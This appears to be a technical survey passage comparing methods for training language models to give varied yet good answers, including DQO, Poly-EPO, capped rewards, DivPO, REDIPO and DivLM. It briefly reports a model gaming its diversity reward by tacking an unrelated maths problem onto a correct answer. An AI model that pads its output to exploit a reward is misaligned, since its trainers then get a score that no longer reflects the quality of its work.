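*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) replaces average distance with a measure of volume. Its method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), turns each of $k$ responses into a vector of length 1 and puts the similarities between them in a matrix $L$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity $s$, it equals $1 - s^2$, which is 1 for unrelated responses, 0.84 at a similarity of 0.4, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0 for copies. In a larger group, one exact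 copy reduces the volume to zero, however far apart the other responses are.

The measure comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability models for choosing varied sets of items. They make the probability of choosing a set proportional to its determinant, so sets of similar items are rare. DQO trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(y_i) + \alpha \log \det L\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

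where α sets the weight of variety. Chen and colleagues divide rewards by an empirical maximum to keep them on a scale comparable to the diversity score. At α = 1, a gain of 0.2 in the reward of one of two responses makes up for a rise in their similarity from 0 to about 0.43.

They also derive an ideal distribution over whole groups. When α equals β, a group's probability is proportional to the squared volume spanned by its response vectors. A response's meaning sets the direction of its vector, and its reward and reference probability set the length. Good responses with different meanings therefore span the most volume.

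A policy that samples each response independently can't generally reach this ideal. If the only options are a heist story and a ghost story that are unrelated and equally good, the ideal distribution over pairs always gives one of each. The best an independent policy can do is choose each story half the time, and half its pairs will then contain the same story twice. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids this limit by having the model write several answers in one output, as VPO does. But its reward counts how many answers belong to a known set of correct ones, and a request for a story has no such set.

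### Keeping the score finite

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one exact copy would outweigh any reward. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$, which raises every diagonal entry of $L$ from 1 to 2. The table compares the scores for groups of four.

| Four stories | Average distance | det L | det(L + I) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.61 |
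| Two pairs of copies, the pairs unrelated | 0.67 | 0 | 9 | 2.20 |
| All different, similarity 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 13.1 | 2.57 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 1 | 16 | 2.77 |

Adding the identity matrix keeps the two middle rows in the same order. Four equally similar stories score higher than the two pairs of copies until the similarity among the four reaches about 0.70.

The order also holds for policies that sample independently. A policy that splits its output evenly between two unrelated ideas has an expected average distance of 0.50, compared with 0.45 for a policy that spreads evenly over four ideas at similarity 0.4. For groups of four, the expected log determinant is 2.06 for the first policy and 2.27 for the second, so DQO gives the second policy a higher score.

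Volume also has a fault, because it measures whether a story's vector adds a new direction rather than whether the story adds a new idea. Suppose a group contains an unrelated heist story and ghost story, and the vector for a haunted-bank story lies exactly halfway between theirs. The determinant with the identity added is 6, the same as if the third story were a copy of the heist. Average distance does even worse here, scoring the group 0.67 with the copy and 0.53 with the haunted-bank story. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an exact blend is unlikely, but a story that combines two earlier ideas may still add little to the score.

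### Giving each response its share

Like ROSA, DQO credits response $i$ with the difference between the group's score and the score the group would have without it:

$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

Here $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix for the other responses. In the earlier group of four programming jokes, two play on "bug" and the other two each use a different idea. If we treat the bug jokes as copies of each other and the different ideas as unrelated, each bug joke earns log 1.5, or 0.41, at α = 1, and each of the other two earns log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the score of the remaining group reduces the noise in each update. It doesn't change the average direction of training, because that score doesn't depend on the response being scored.

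How this credit affects training also depends on the algorithm. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any bonus that is equal for all members of a group. In the table above, all four stories in each row earn equal leave-one-out credit, so GRPO would get no diversity signal from these groups, only from groups in which some responses are more redundant than others. PPO, which Chen and colleagues used for stories, summaries and instructions, doesn't subtract a group average, so it can still favour one kind of group over another.

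Fu and colleagues also show that a response's average distance from the others is equivalent to its leave-one-out credit for the group's average distance, once both are standardised within the group. A pairwise bonus can therefore already be a form of set-level scoring. DQO differs in the formula it uses to measure the set's variety.

### City recommendations

Chen and colleagues compared the formulas by training models to recommend a city to visit, with a reason, and sampling each model 100 times.

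| Training | Recommendations out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| DQO with average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

With average distance, two cities still received 85% of the recommendations, as expected from the two-cluster argument. The determinant produced eleven cities instead of four, but seven of the eleven appeared only once. The chance that two recommendations name the same city was about 94% with GRPO, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from having a diversity term at all.

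The test doesn't show why the two cities dominated. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the southern United States, and Chen and colleagues don't report how far apart the embedding model placed them.

Fu and colleagues tested both formulas on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, where variety meant visiting different places or using different kinds of action. Both formulas raised variety compared with training without a diversity term, but neither consistently kept the success rate higher than the other did. When the aim was varied locations, the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5% with average distance and to 87.8% with the determinant. When the aim was varied actions, it fell to 86.8% with average distance and stayed at 91.6% with the determinant. Each figure comes from one training run. The results also don't show which formula produced more variety, because Fu and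 colleagues measured it on a different scale for each.

### Instructions, summaries and stories

For open-ended tasks, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with groups of four responses. They measured quality with the same reward model they used in training. The table gives results on Dolly, a set of written instructions, with variety measured over ten responses.

| Training | Distinct 4-grams | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
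|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO, α = 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| DQO, α = 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| DQO, α = 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| DQO, α = 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

At α = 1, DQO produced more varied and better responses than PPO, but GRPO-Unlikeliness came close on both measures without using embeddings. Raising α made the wording more varied but lowered the quality of a single response. Larger groups also increased variety. With only two responses per group, the share of distinct 4-grams was 0.62, slightly below PPO's.

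The effect on single-response quality is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. Another table lists scores of 6.56 at α = 1 and 6.41 at α = 2 for what appear to be the same DQO runs. The best-of-ten scores in the two tables agree to within 0.01, but the single-response scores at α = 1 differ by 0.64, which is more than DQO's lead over PPO. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the single-response score by 0.50 in one table and 0.15 in the other.

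The weight of the identity matrix matters as much as α. Halving this weight at α = 1 raised distinct 4-grams from 0.69 to 0.83 and slightly improved quality, from 6.56 to 6.72. Reducing it to a tenth raised distinct 4-grams to 0.96, but quality fell to 3.44. With so little of the identity added, near-copies are penalized much more heavily, and variety dominates the reward.

Chen and colleagues compare DQO with PPO on news summaries and on stories of three or four sentences, but they plot the results without listing PPO's scores. They report that DQO had similar or better quality for a single response and more variety on every measure. DQO's single-response scores were 11.08 for summaries and 10.44 for stories. Changing the embedding model lowered the summary score to as little as 10.39 but hardly affected the story score.

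GPT-4o-mini scored the variety of both summaries and stories at 0.4 for PPO and 0.8 for DQO, but its comments on the stories make the gain look less impressive. According to those comments, most of the PPO model's stories opened with an older woman pausing, whereas DQO's introduced characters with different names and professions. But DQO's stories also shared a structure, in which retired people reflect on their past. Under NoveltyBench's rule, new names alone wouldn't make these different stories.

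A small human study supports the direction of the result. For 18 prompts across the four tasks, people compared four responses from DQO with four from the baseline and rated which set was more varied on a scale from 0 to 1. DQO averaged 0.66 and never scored below 0.5. Chen and colleagues say these ratings correlate highly with the judge model's, but the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.41. The two sets of ratings mostly matched on which system was more varied, but much less on which prompts showed the largest difference.

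DQO can also reward irrelevant text, as the bonus for four-token sequences did. In a mathematics test where the reward depended only on the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then write about an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response, but the model then followed a correct answer about Bobby's lunch breaks with a new problem about Bobby's dog. They avoided these additions by using a reward model that scores the whole response.

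### Polychromic objectives

DQO adds variety to reward, so a group can compensate for low variety with high quality. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the two instead. For a set of $n$ attempts, the score is

$$f(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(y_i)\right) d(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that are distinct, or zero if they are all the same. Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Training compares the score with the average for other sets and gives every member of the set the same credit. An unsuccessful attempt can therefore gain probability if it appears in a varied set with successful ones.

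Hamid and colleagues trained small networks to move through grid worlds and carry out instructions such as picking up a key. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The method had the highest success rate in three of five environments and was within one percentage point of the best baseline in the other two. In the most complex environment, it succeeded 45.2% of the time and PPO 38.8%. Its advantage was larger when the network had many attempts or started in an unfamiliar room.

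They also trained a small transformer to output triangles from a graph it wasn't given. It produced more distinct triangles than a PPO-trained version but slightly fewer valid ones.

These experiments have little bearing on open-ended text. A program can check whether an agent completed its task and list the rooms it visited, but judgements of a story's quality and its difference from other stories are uncertain. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable diversity function can be hard to design.

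*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models but tests it only on mathematics and synthetic problems. The policy writes eight solutions, and a judge model groups them by strategy. Training then forms many smaller sets from these solutions. Each set's score is its mean reward multiplied by the number of strategies in the set and divided by the set's size. Each solution's credit is the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

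### When a poor response benefits from its companions

Sharing credit makes individual updates noisy. If three excellent stories and one bad story are in a high-scoring set, the bad story gains as much as the others. Averaging over many sets reduces this noise, because a story that usually lowers the score will appear in lower-scoring sets on average. *SPIRAL* (2026) assigns credit the same way but doesn't need a diversity function.

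Averaging doesn't help if the objective favours the bad story. Hamid and colleagues contrast shared credit with leave-one-out credit, but for the same set score both give the same expected gradient, because the score of the other responses doesn't depend on the response in question. Multiplying average quality by variety causes a more lasting problem, because it can reward a worthless new idea as much as an excellent repeat. Three excellent stories and one worthless one, all different, score 0.75 × 1, the same as four excellent stories of which two share an idea (1 × 0.75).

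The table applies three designs to a group of eight stories. Seven are excellent, share one idea and score 1, while the eighth has an unrelated idea and scores 0. Each figure is a story's credit relative to the group's average. The DQO row uses α = 1, and the Poly-EPO row uses every possible set of four stories.

| Design | Each excellent story | The worthless story |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING | +0.018 | −0.125 |
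| DQO | +0.055 | −0.385 |
| Poly-EPO | −0.009 | +0.063 |

Under DARLING, a worthless story earns nothing. DQO also favours the excellent stories, but it would favour the worthless one if α exceeded about 1.8. In the groups of four that Chen and colleagues used, with three excellent copies, the limit would be about 2.5. Poly-EPO raises the probability of the worthless story and lowers that of the excellent ones.

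If those two stories were the only possible outputs, even the optimal policy under Poly-EPO, with sets of four and no KL penalty, would write the worthless one about 21% of the time. With the original polychromic score, which is zero for uniform sets, the figure would be 37%. The incentive weakens when there are more good ideas. If a policy divides its output equally between two excellent, unrelated ideas, Poly-EPO's score still raises the probability of a worthless new story, but with three such ideas it lowers that probability. ROSA's set maximum avoids the problem because a response that scores zero under every reward function never raises the maximum.

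Orney and colleagues defend rewarding some failures as a form of optimism. They argue that a programmer shouldn't abandon a promising method because the first version fails its tests, and that a model that keeps trying may eventually succeed. They also consider it an advantage that this incentive needn't fade as accuracy rises. Their argument suits problems where a failed strategy can later produce a correct answer. It is less convincing for stories, because a reader who gets the failed attempt gains nothing from what the policy may learn later.

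On mathematics, Poly-EPO did better than an individual bonus based on the same kind of clustering. During training, the number of strategies among correct solutions fell with GRPO, stayed about level with the individual bonus and rose with Poly-EPO. On held-out problems, the untrained model overtook both GRPO and the individual bonus with as few as 32 attempts, while Poly-EPO kept improving. This is the closest comparison between individual and set-level rewards, but it doesn't fully isolate that difference, because the individual bonus was added to the reward and its effect depended on a chosen weight. Poly-EPO's published update also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change that greatly strengthened DARLING's bonus on open-ended prompts.

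## Does capping the reward leave room for other good answers?

A diversity bonus has to outweigh the incentive to produce only the highest-scoring responses. A satisficing reward weakens that incentive because it stops rising, or nearly stops, once a response is good enough. An excellent story then earns little more than a very good one, so training favors it less strongly.

### Flattening the top of the scale

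*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives such a reward from a definition of success. A response is good if it would beat a chosen response to the same prompt, whose score $R_0$ serves as the bar. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating it is $\sigma(R(y) - R_0)$. The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability:

$$u(y) = \log \sigma\big(R(y) - R_0\big)$$

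With this reward, the optimal policy weights each response by its reference probability times $\sigma(R(y) - R_0)^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, the second factor is the probability that the response would win ten out of ten independent comparisons against a response with reward $R_0$.

Suppose two stories score 2 and 6 points above the bar. Their raw scores differ by 4, so at β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the odds are $e^{40}$ to 1 in favour of the better story. The transform changes the scores to −0.127 and −0.002, which differ by about 0.12, and the odds fall to about 3.5 to 1. Below the bar, the transformed reward is close to a straight line, so bad answers are still heavily penalised. The odds are about 17 trillion to 1 in favour of the story that scores 6 over one that scores 3 points below the bar.

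Using the probability as the reward, instead of its logarithm, flattens both ends of the scale. The two good stories then have odds of 3.2 to 1, but a story 3 below the bar is only 1.6 times as likely as one 6 below it. Training would do little to improve a policy that starts with very bad answers.

The protection also weakens as β gets smaller. At β = 0.01, the log-sigmoid odds between the two good stories are about 250,000 to 1, up from 3.5 to 1. The odds between the best possible story and one exactly at the bar can reach $2^{1/\beta}$ to 1, which is about 1,000 to 1 at β = 0.1 and a million to 1 at β = 0.05.

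Ordinary GRPO undoes much of the flattening because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four stories score 2, 3, 4 and 6 above the bar, their transformed rewards lie within 0.13 of each other, but after the division their advantages range from −1.6 to 1.0. Raw scores would give advantages from −1.2 to 1.5.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* used PPO, which doesn't have this step, to train a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless at several strengths of the KL penalty. The paper transformed the reward to reduce reward hacking and to improve responses to prompts that ordinary training neglects. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at the same distance from the reference model. Win rates don't measure repetition, so the argument that this transform preserves variety rests on the formula.

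### Hard thresholds and target scores

A hard threshold gives a reward of 1 to any response that scores at or above it and 0 to the rest. Two good stories then keep the same relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. At β = 0.1, a story just below it becomes 22,000 times less likely, relative to one just above it, than it was under the reference model, even though the reward model may not be accurate enough to rank the two correctly. Using the raw score as the reward up to the threshold, and a constant reward above it, removes the jump.

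Developers can also set a target for the policy's average score and find the policy that reaches it while staying closest to the reference model. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with a multiplier λ in place of 1/β. Training raises λ when the average is below the target and lowers it when the average is above, so in effect the target determines β. This keeps training from pushing the average score ever higher, but it doesn't cap the reward of any single response.

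For example, a heist story scores 1.0, a ghost story 0.8 and a dull story 0, and the reference model finds all three equally likely. A target of 0.90 gives them shares of about 63%, 34% and 3%. Raising the target to 0.95 favours the heist story more, with shares of about 76%, 24% and 0.2%. If a developer instead caps each score at 0.8 and keeps the λ from the 0.95 target, the heist and ghost stories have the same score, so each gets just under half of the output, and the dull story gets 0.5%.

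### What a tie leaves in place

Even a perfect cap only makes responses tie in reward, and tied responses keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference model. A cap can therefore slow further narrowing, but it can't bring back an answer that earlier training has made rare.

Actual training can also favor some outputs over others that earn the same reward. This happened when Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama to invent people, using a hard threshold that gave every well-formed output the same reward. They measured variety as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over first names, cities and occupations. Variety was 24.1% for the untrained model, 20.4% after DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and 8.5% after DPO on the model's fresh outputs.

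The first of these falls may be an artefact of sample size, because only 46% of the untrained model's 10,000 outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. DPO on fixed pairs produced more distinct first names than the untrained model, about 2,280 compared with about 1,390. The second fall is real, because the model trained on fresh outputs produced only about 1,160 distinct names from more than twice as many valid outputs as the untrained model.

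To restore a rare answer, training has to favour it over common answers that are equally good. MARA does this by raising the rewards of rare good responses. Other methods do it by choosing which responses to compare.

### Preferring the rarest good answer

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps DPO's loss but changes the training pairs. In Lanchantin and colleagues' story experiments, ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead forms a good pool and a bad pool from the responses to each prompt. A threshold ρ, expressed as a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest scores, sets how close a response must be to the top or bottom score to enter a pool. If the scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 0.3, responses scoring at least 9 enter the good pool and those scoring at most 5 enter the bad pool. DivPO then trains the policy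 to prefer the most unusual good response to the most typical bad one.

At ρ = 0, this reduces to ordinary DPO. At ρ = 0.5, every response belongs to one of the pools. How unusual a response is can be measured by its probability under the policy, how often its words appear in the pool, or a judge model's choice.

In the invented-person task, all valid outputs tied, so both pools contained every valid output and rare names were compared directly with common ones. Training on fresh outputs, with word frequency as the measure, raised average variety to 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for DPO. Both scored about the same for quality on ArmoRM, the attribute-based reward model. Adding pairs of valid and invalid outputs kept the format intact, with 99.8% of outputs valid.

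The second task was to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. The table shows results for 16 responses per title, which together can contain at most 80 different words. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ArmoRM scored the response above one from the untrained model.

| Training | Different words | ArmoRM score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
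| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

Lanchantin and colleagues summarise this experiment as a 74.6% increase in diversity with similar win rates. That increase occurs at ρ = 0.3, where the win rate is almost 16 points below DPO's. At ρ = 0.1, where the win rates match, the number of different words rises by only 10%.

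For full stories, the original Llama model wrote a paragraph around each list of five words. DivPO therefore supplied varied outlines but did not train the model that wrote the stories. For the title "The City of Lost Sounds", 16 paragraphs contained 802 different words with DivPO's lists and 675 with DPO's. But the printed examples from both sets focus on whispers and melodies in a city's streets, and two of DivPO's four include a murmuration of starlings.

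Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on general chat prompts. At ρ = 0.4, DivPO produced 46% more distinct words per prompt than DPO, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.3%, against 41.3% for DPO. They report this as a 2.4% improvement, but the difference is only one percentage point, and the unadjusted win rates have a standard error of about 1.4 points. At ρ = 0.5, responses were twice as long as DPO's and the adjusted win rate fell to 31.3%. In this experiment, DivPO chose unusual responses by their low probability, which may have encouraged longer responses.

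Length can also distort the selection in the other direction. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues find in *Diverse, not Short* that common diversity measures and even reward models favour shorter outputs. They choose preference pairs that balance variety and quality while keeping lengths comparable.

### Restoring answers from the base model

DivPO can only choose among the responses it samples. If a chat model almost never writes a certain kind of story, that story won't be in the pool. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) present REDIPO, a method that looks for missing answers in the base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

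1. The base model and the chat model each write 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The chat model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, keeping the subject.
3. A judge model removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that score well below the chat model's average for that prompt.
4. An embedding model scores each remaining response by its distance from its nearest neighbour.
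5. REDIPO pairs responses with similar rewards, labels the more distinctive one as preferred, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in distinctiveness.
6. The chat model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

In its fifth step, REDIPO can reject a good story simply because others resemble it. In DivPO, by contrast, a common good story is never the rejected response when the two pools don't overlap, so training doesn't directly lower its probability.

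The table gives the number of distinct semantic classes in ten responses on NoveltyBench. Samuel and colleagues trained the DPO and DivPO versions themselves.

| Model | Base | Chat | DPO | DivPO | REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

REDIPO recovered 55% to 72% of the gap between the chat model and the base model. Some of that gap isn't worth recovering, because the base models' poor answers can also count as distinct. On Llama, DivPO avoided most of the loss that DPO caused but added nothing to the chat model's variety. That fits Lanchantin and colleagues' results on chat prompts, where DivPO at ρ = 0.3 and 0.4 used about as many different words as the untrained model, while DPO used far fewer.

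The sample outputs show changes in content. When asked for a monster that lives underground, the Qwen chat model repeatedly produced translucent child spirits with names like Glimmermaw. After REDIPO, its monsters included a watcher made of fractured glass and a stone spider, though one printed example still grows out of a lost child's silence. When asked to name a combat sport, the DPO version of Llama gave boxing all ten times, while the REDIPO version also gave judo, wrestling and karate.

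The loss in quality was modest. Qwen's score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions marked out of 10, fell from 7.45 to 7.04, which is within the margin of error. Llama's accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as length limits, fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. DPO and DivPO lowered it more, to 64.5% and 60.4%. Scores on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts changed by less than a point.

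Samuel and colleagues removed the steps one at a time on OLMo. Choosing pairs at random gave 5.76 classes, barely above the chat model's 5.57, so adding the base model's answers to the data isn't enough without a preference for distinctive ones. Skipping the rewriting step gave 6.64. Removing the quality filter or the limit on reward differences left variety above 7.1 classes. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.34 and 0.16 respectively, but both drops are within the margin of error, so the evidence that these steps protect quality is weak. None of the tests used the chat model's responses alone, so they don't show how much the base model contributes.

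Rewriting also loses some of the material it is meant to preserve. One team member checked 30 rewrites per model and judged that 93% of OLMo's, 87% of Llama's and 70% of Qwen's kept at least part of the subject.

### Paying for variety only above a quality bar

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, put the threshold inside the reward. Their method, DivLM, applies three pass-or-fail checks to each story: whether it follows the prompt, whether it is complete, and whether it is free of remarks such as "Here is your story". The quality reward is the share of checks passed, or −1 if the text is malformed. A separate diversity reward, between 0 and 1, applies only when quality reaches a threshold τ:

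$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{quality}}(y) & \text{if } R_{\text{quality}}(y) < \tau \\ R_{\text{quality}}(y) + R_{\text{diversity}}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The quality reward has a hard cap of 1, which adequate and brilliant stories both earn. The diversity reward averages scores for genre, tone, narrative style and named entities such as characters. A judge model sorts each of the ten stories in a group into one of nine genres, and a story earns less when its genre is overrepresented. If all ten are fantasy, each gets a genre score of 0. If six are fantasy and the other four are each a different genre, the fantasy stories get 0.5 and the others get 1.

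Solati Dehkordi and Lampos set τ at 2/3, so a story can fail one check and still earn the diversity reward. An unfinished story with a diversity score of 0.7 earns 1.37, while a finished one with a score of 0.2 earns only 1.2. With τ = 1, the finished story would always earn more. Even so, 98.5% of the trained Llama model's stories were complete. The published comparisons don't include a run without the threshold, so they don't show whether it prevented worse behaviour.

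Before reinforcement learning, DivLM also trains the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then adds 60% of the weight changes that turned the base model into a chat model. The table shows the two stages separately for Llama-3.1-8B. Quality is the average pass rate on the three checks and a coherence test. Distance is the average embedding distance between stories.

| Training | Quality | Diversity reward | Distance |
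|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| Fiction training only | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Both | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

Training on fiction raises the diversity reward more than reinforcement learning starting from the chat model does. Reinforcement learning adds about twice as much when it follows the fiction training, which suggests that the reward works better when the policy already produces varied stories. REDIPO uses the base model for the same reason.

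The diversity reward is a biased test of DivLM because DivLM was trained to optimise it. The embedding distance, which wasn't part of the reward, also rose, but it stayed below the 0.297 measured for human-written stories. Three people rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality, while DQO, the determinant-based method, scored 2.82 and 4.01. The raters didn't score the original chat model, so it is unclear whether DivLM's stories became better or worse in ways that the three checks miss.

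DDPO, which weights each DPO comparison by how unusual the preferred response is but has no quality threshold, did much worse. The same raters gave its stories 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, even though its embedding distance was slightly higher than DivLM's. Samuel and colleagues also found that DDPO produced more distinct classes than REDIPO on Qwen (6.83 against 5.88) but scored lower on MT-Bench (5.29 against 7.38). DDPO learns from human-written stories, so the missing threshold may not fully explain these results.

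### Setting the bar for each prompt

Unlike ordinary training, training with a capped reward depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The table shows what happens when the developer misplaces the bar, using the earlier stories that score 6 and 2 points above the true bar and 3 points below it, with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities.

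| Bar used | Best story to other good story | Best story to bad story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 to 1 | 17 trillion to 1 |
| 3 too low | 1.07 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 6 too low | 1.003 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 too high | 310,000 to 1 | 10²⁵ to 1 or more |

A bar that is too high removes most of the benefit, and one that is far too low lets bad stories through. A single fixed bar would probably be too high for some prompts and far too low for others.

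*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* estimates a threshold score for each prompt. For helpfulness, the model writes 64 responses before reinforcement learning, and the threshold is the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, the threshold is the score of a stock refusal.

Setting the cap at a percentile solves the zero-point problem, but a percentile measures only relative quality. If the model writes poor sonnets, one at the 85th percentile is still poor, and the reward flattens before the policy becomes good. Most of the model's holiday suggestions will fall below the cap even if nearly all of them are good, and differences in their scores will still fully affect the reward.

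Because DivPO sets its pools using the range of scores, adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the pools. But one extreme score can distort the range. If a reward model wrongly gives 22 to one response and the others score between 2 and 12, then at ρ = 0.3 the good pool starts at 16 and contains only the wrongly scored response.

REDIPO's filter removes responses that score below 85% of the chat model's average for the prompt. The effect of this rule depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. An average of 20 gives a floor of 17, but an average of 2 gives a floor of 1.7, and an average of −10 gives −8.5, which is above the average. REDIPO also limits the score difference within a pair, and Samuel and colleagues set this limit at 6 points after looking at the spread of scores. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry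 scale, the better response in a pair with a 6-point gap would win 99.8% of comparisons, so REDIPO can train the policy to prefer a clearly worse response. When they tested limits of 1, 3 and 6, looser limits gave more variety and slightly lower MT-Bench scores.

Judging each response as acceptable or not, as DivLM does, sets a threshold that means the same thing for every prompt. The yes-or-no labels that Fang and colleagues added to comparison data could do the same if they came from readers. The policy also has to be able to reach the threshold. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added back 40% or less of the chat model's weight changes, the policy never stayed above the threshold, so it never got sustained training for variety.

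### When the best answer really is better

A cap discards information about quality along with noise. In the first example, the two good stories differ by 4 points, so raters would prefer the better one in 98% of comparisons. With the log-sigmoid reward at β = 0.1, the policy still writes the weaker one 22% of the time. Someone who asks for several stories may welcome the variety, but someone who asks for one has about a one-in-five chance of getting the weaker story.

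It is unclear how much that person loses, because a large score gap can reflect either a trivial flaw or a serious one. The cap does little harm if the flaw is trivial, but a serious flaw means the cap is set too low.

For requests with one outstanding answer, such as the most reliable way to back up a computer, developers could raise or remove the cap. Methods that prefer rare answers need more care on these requests because they make the common answer less likely, which may be common because it is right. Samuel and colleagues warn that using REDIPO on factual or tightly constrained tasks could encourage varied but incorrect responses. They trained it only on brainstorming, creative writing and open questions.

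## Can a model be trained to sample good answers in proportion to their reward?

Capping a reward changes the target distribution only indirectly. Developers can instead choose the distribution first and look for a training method that produces it. In the simplest version of reward-proportional sampling, an answer that scores twice as high as another should appear twice as often.

Suppose three answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Sampling in proportion to reward gives them about 42%, 37% and 21% of the output. Under the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, their shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Proportional sampling produces the two good answers almost equally often, but it also produces the mediocre answer about a fifth of the time.

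These proportions depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every score changes the shares to 37%, 35% and 28%, but leaves the exponential shares unchanged. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so developers have to convert them to positive numbers first, and the choice of conversion determines how much variety remains. For example, raising the three scores to the tenth power gives shares of 74%, 26% and 0.1%, close to the exponential result.

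The number of answers at each reward level matters too. If one excellent story scores 1 and a thousand poor ones score 0.01 each, the poor stories together make up 91% of the samples. Most strings of words aren't stories, so a usable target must either give those strings almost no reward or multiply the reward by the reference model's probability.

### GFlowNet fine-tuning

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a family of methods for training a policy to sample in proportion to reward. Researchers first developed them for tasks such as designing molecules, where they wanted many good candidates. The target is

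$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} R(y')$$

The normalising constant $Z$ adds up the rewards of all possible responses, which nobody can compute for text. One solution, called trajectory balance, treats $\log Z$ as another quantity to learn and minimises

$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

This loss is zero for every response only when the policy matches the target. In the three-answer example, $Z$ is 2.4, and the best answer's loss is zero when the policy gives it a probability of 1/2.4.

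Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, avoid estimating $Z$ by comparing different places where a response could stop. If a one-sentence story has a reward of 0.2 and a longer version that continues it has a reward of 0.4, the policy should produce the longer version twice as often. Their loss adds up the squared errors in these ratios for every pair of stopping points $i < j$:

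$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_{1:j})}{\pi(y_{1:i})} - \log \frac{R(y_{1:j})}{R(y_{1:i})}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi(y_{1:i})$ is the probability that the policy writes the first $i$ tokens and then stops. The loss needs a reward for each stopping point. Hu and colleagues' rewards are language-model probabilities, which are defined for fragments as well as whole texts. A reward model trained on finished stories would have to score every fragment, and those scores might be unreliable.

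Training doesn't have to use fresh samples from the policy. Hu and colleagues mix current samples with samples drawn at other temperatures and stored samples from earlier in training, so a rare good answer can keep influencing the policy after the policy stops producing it.

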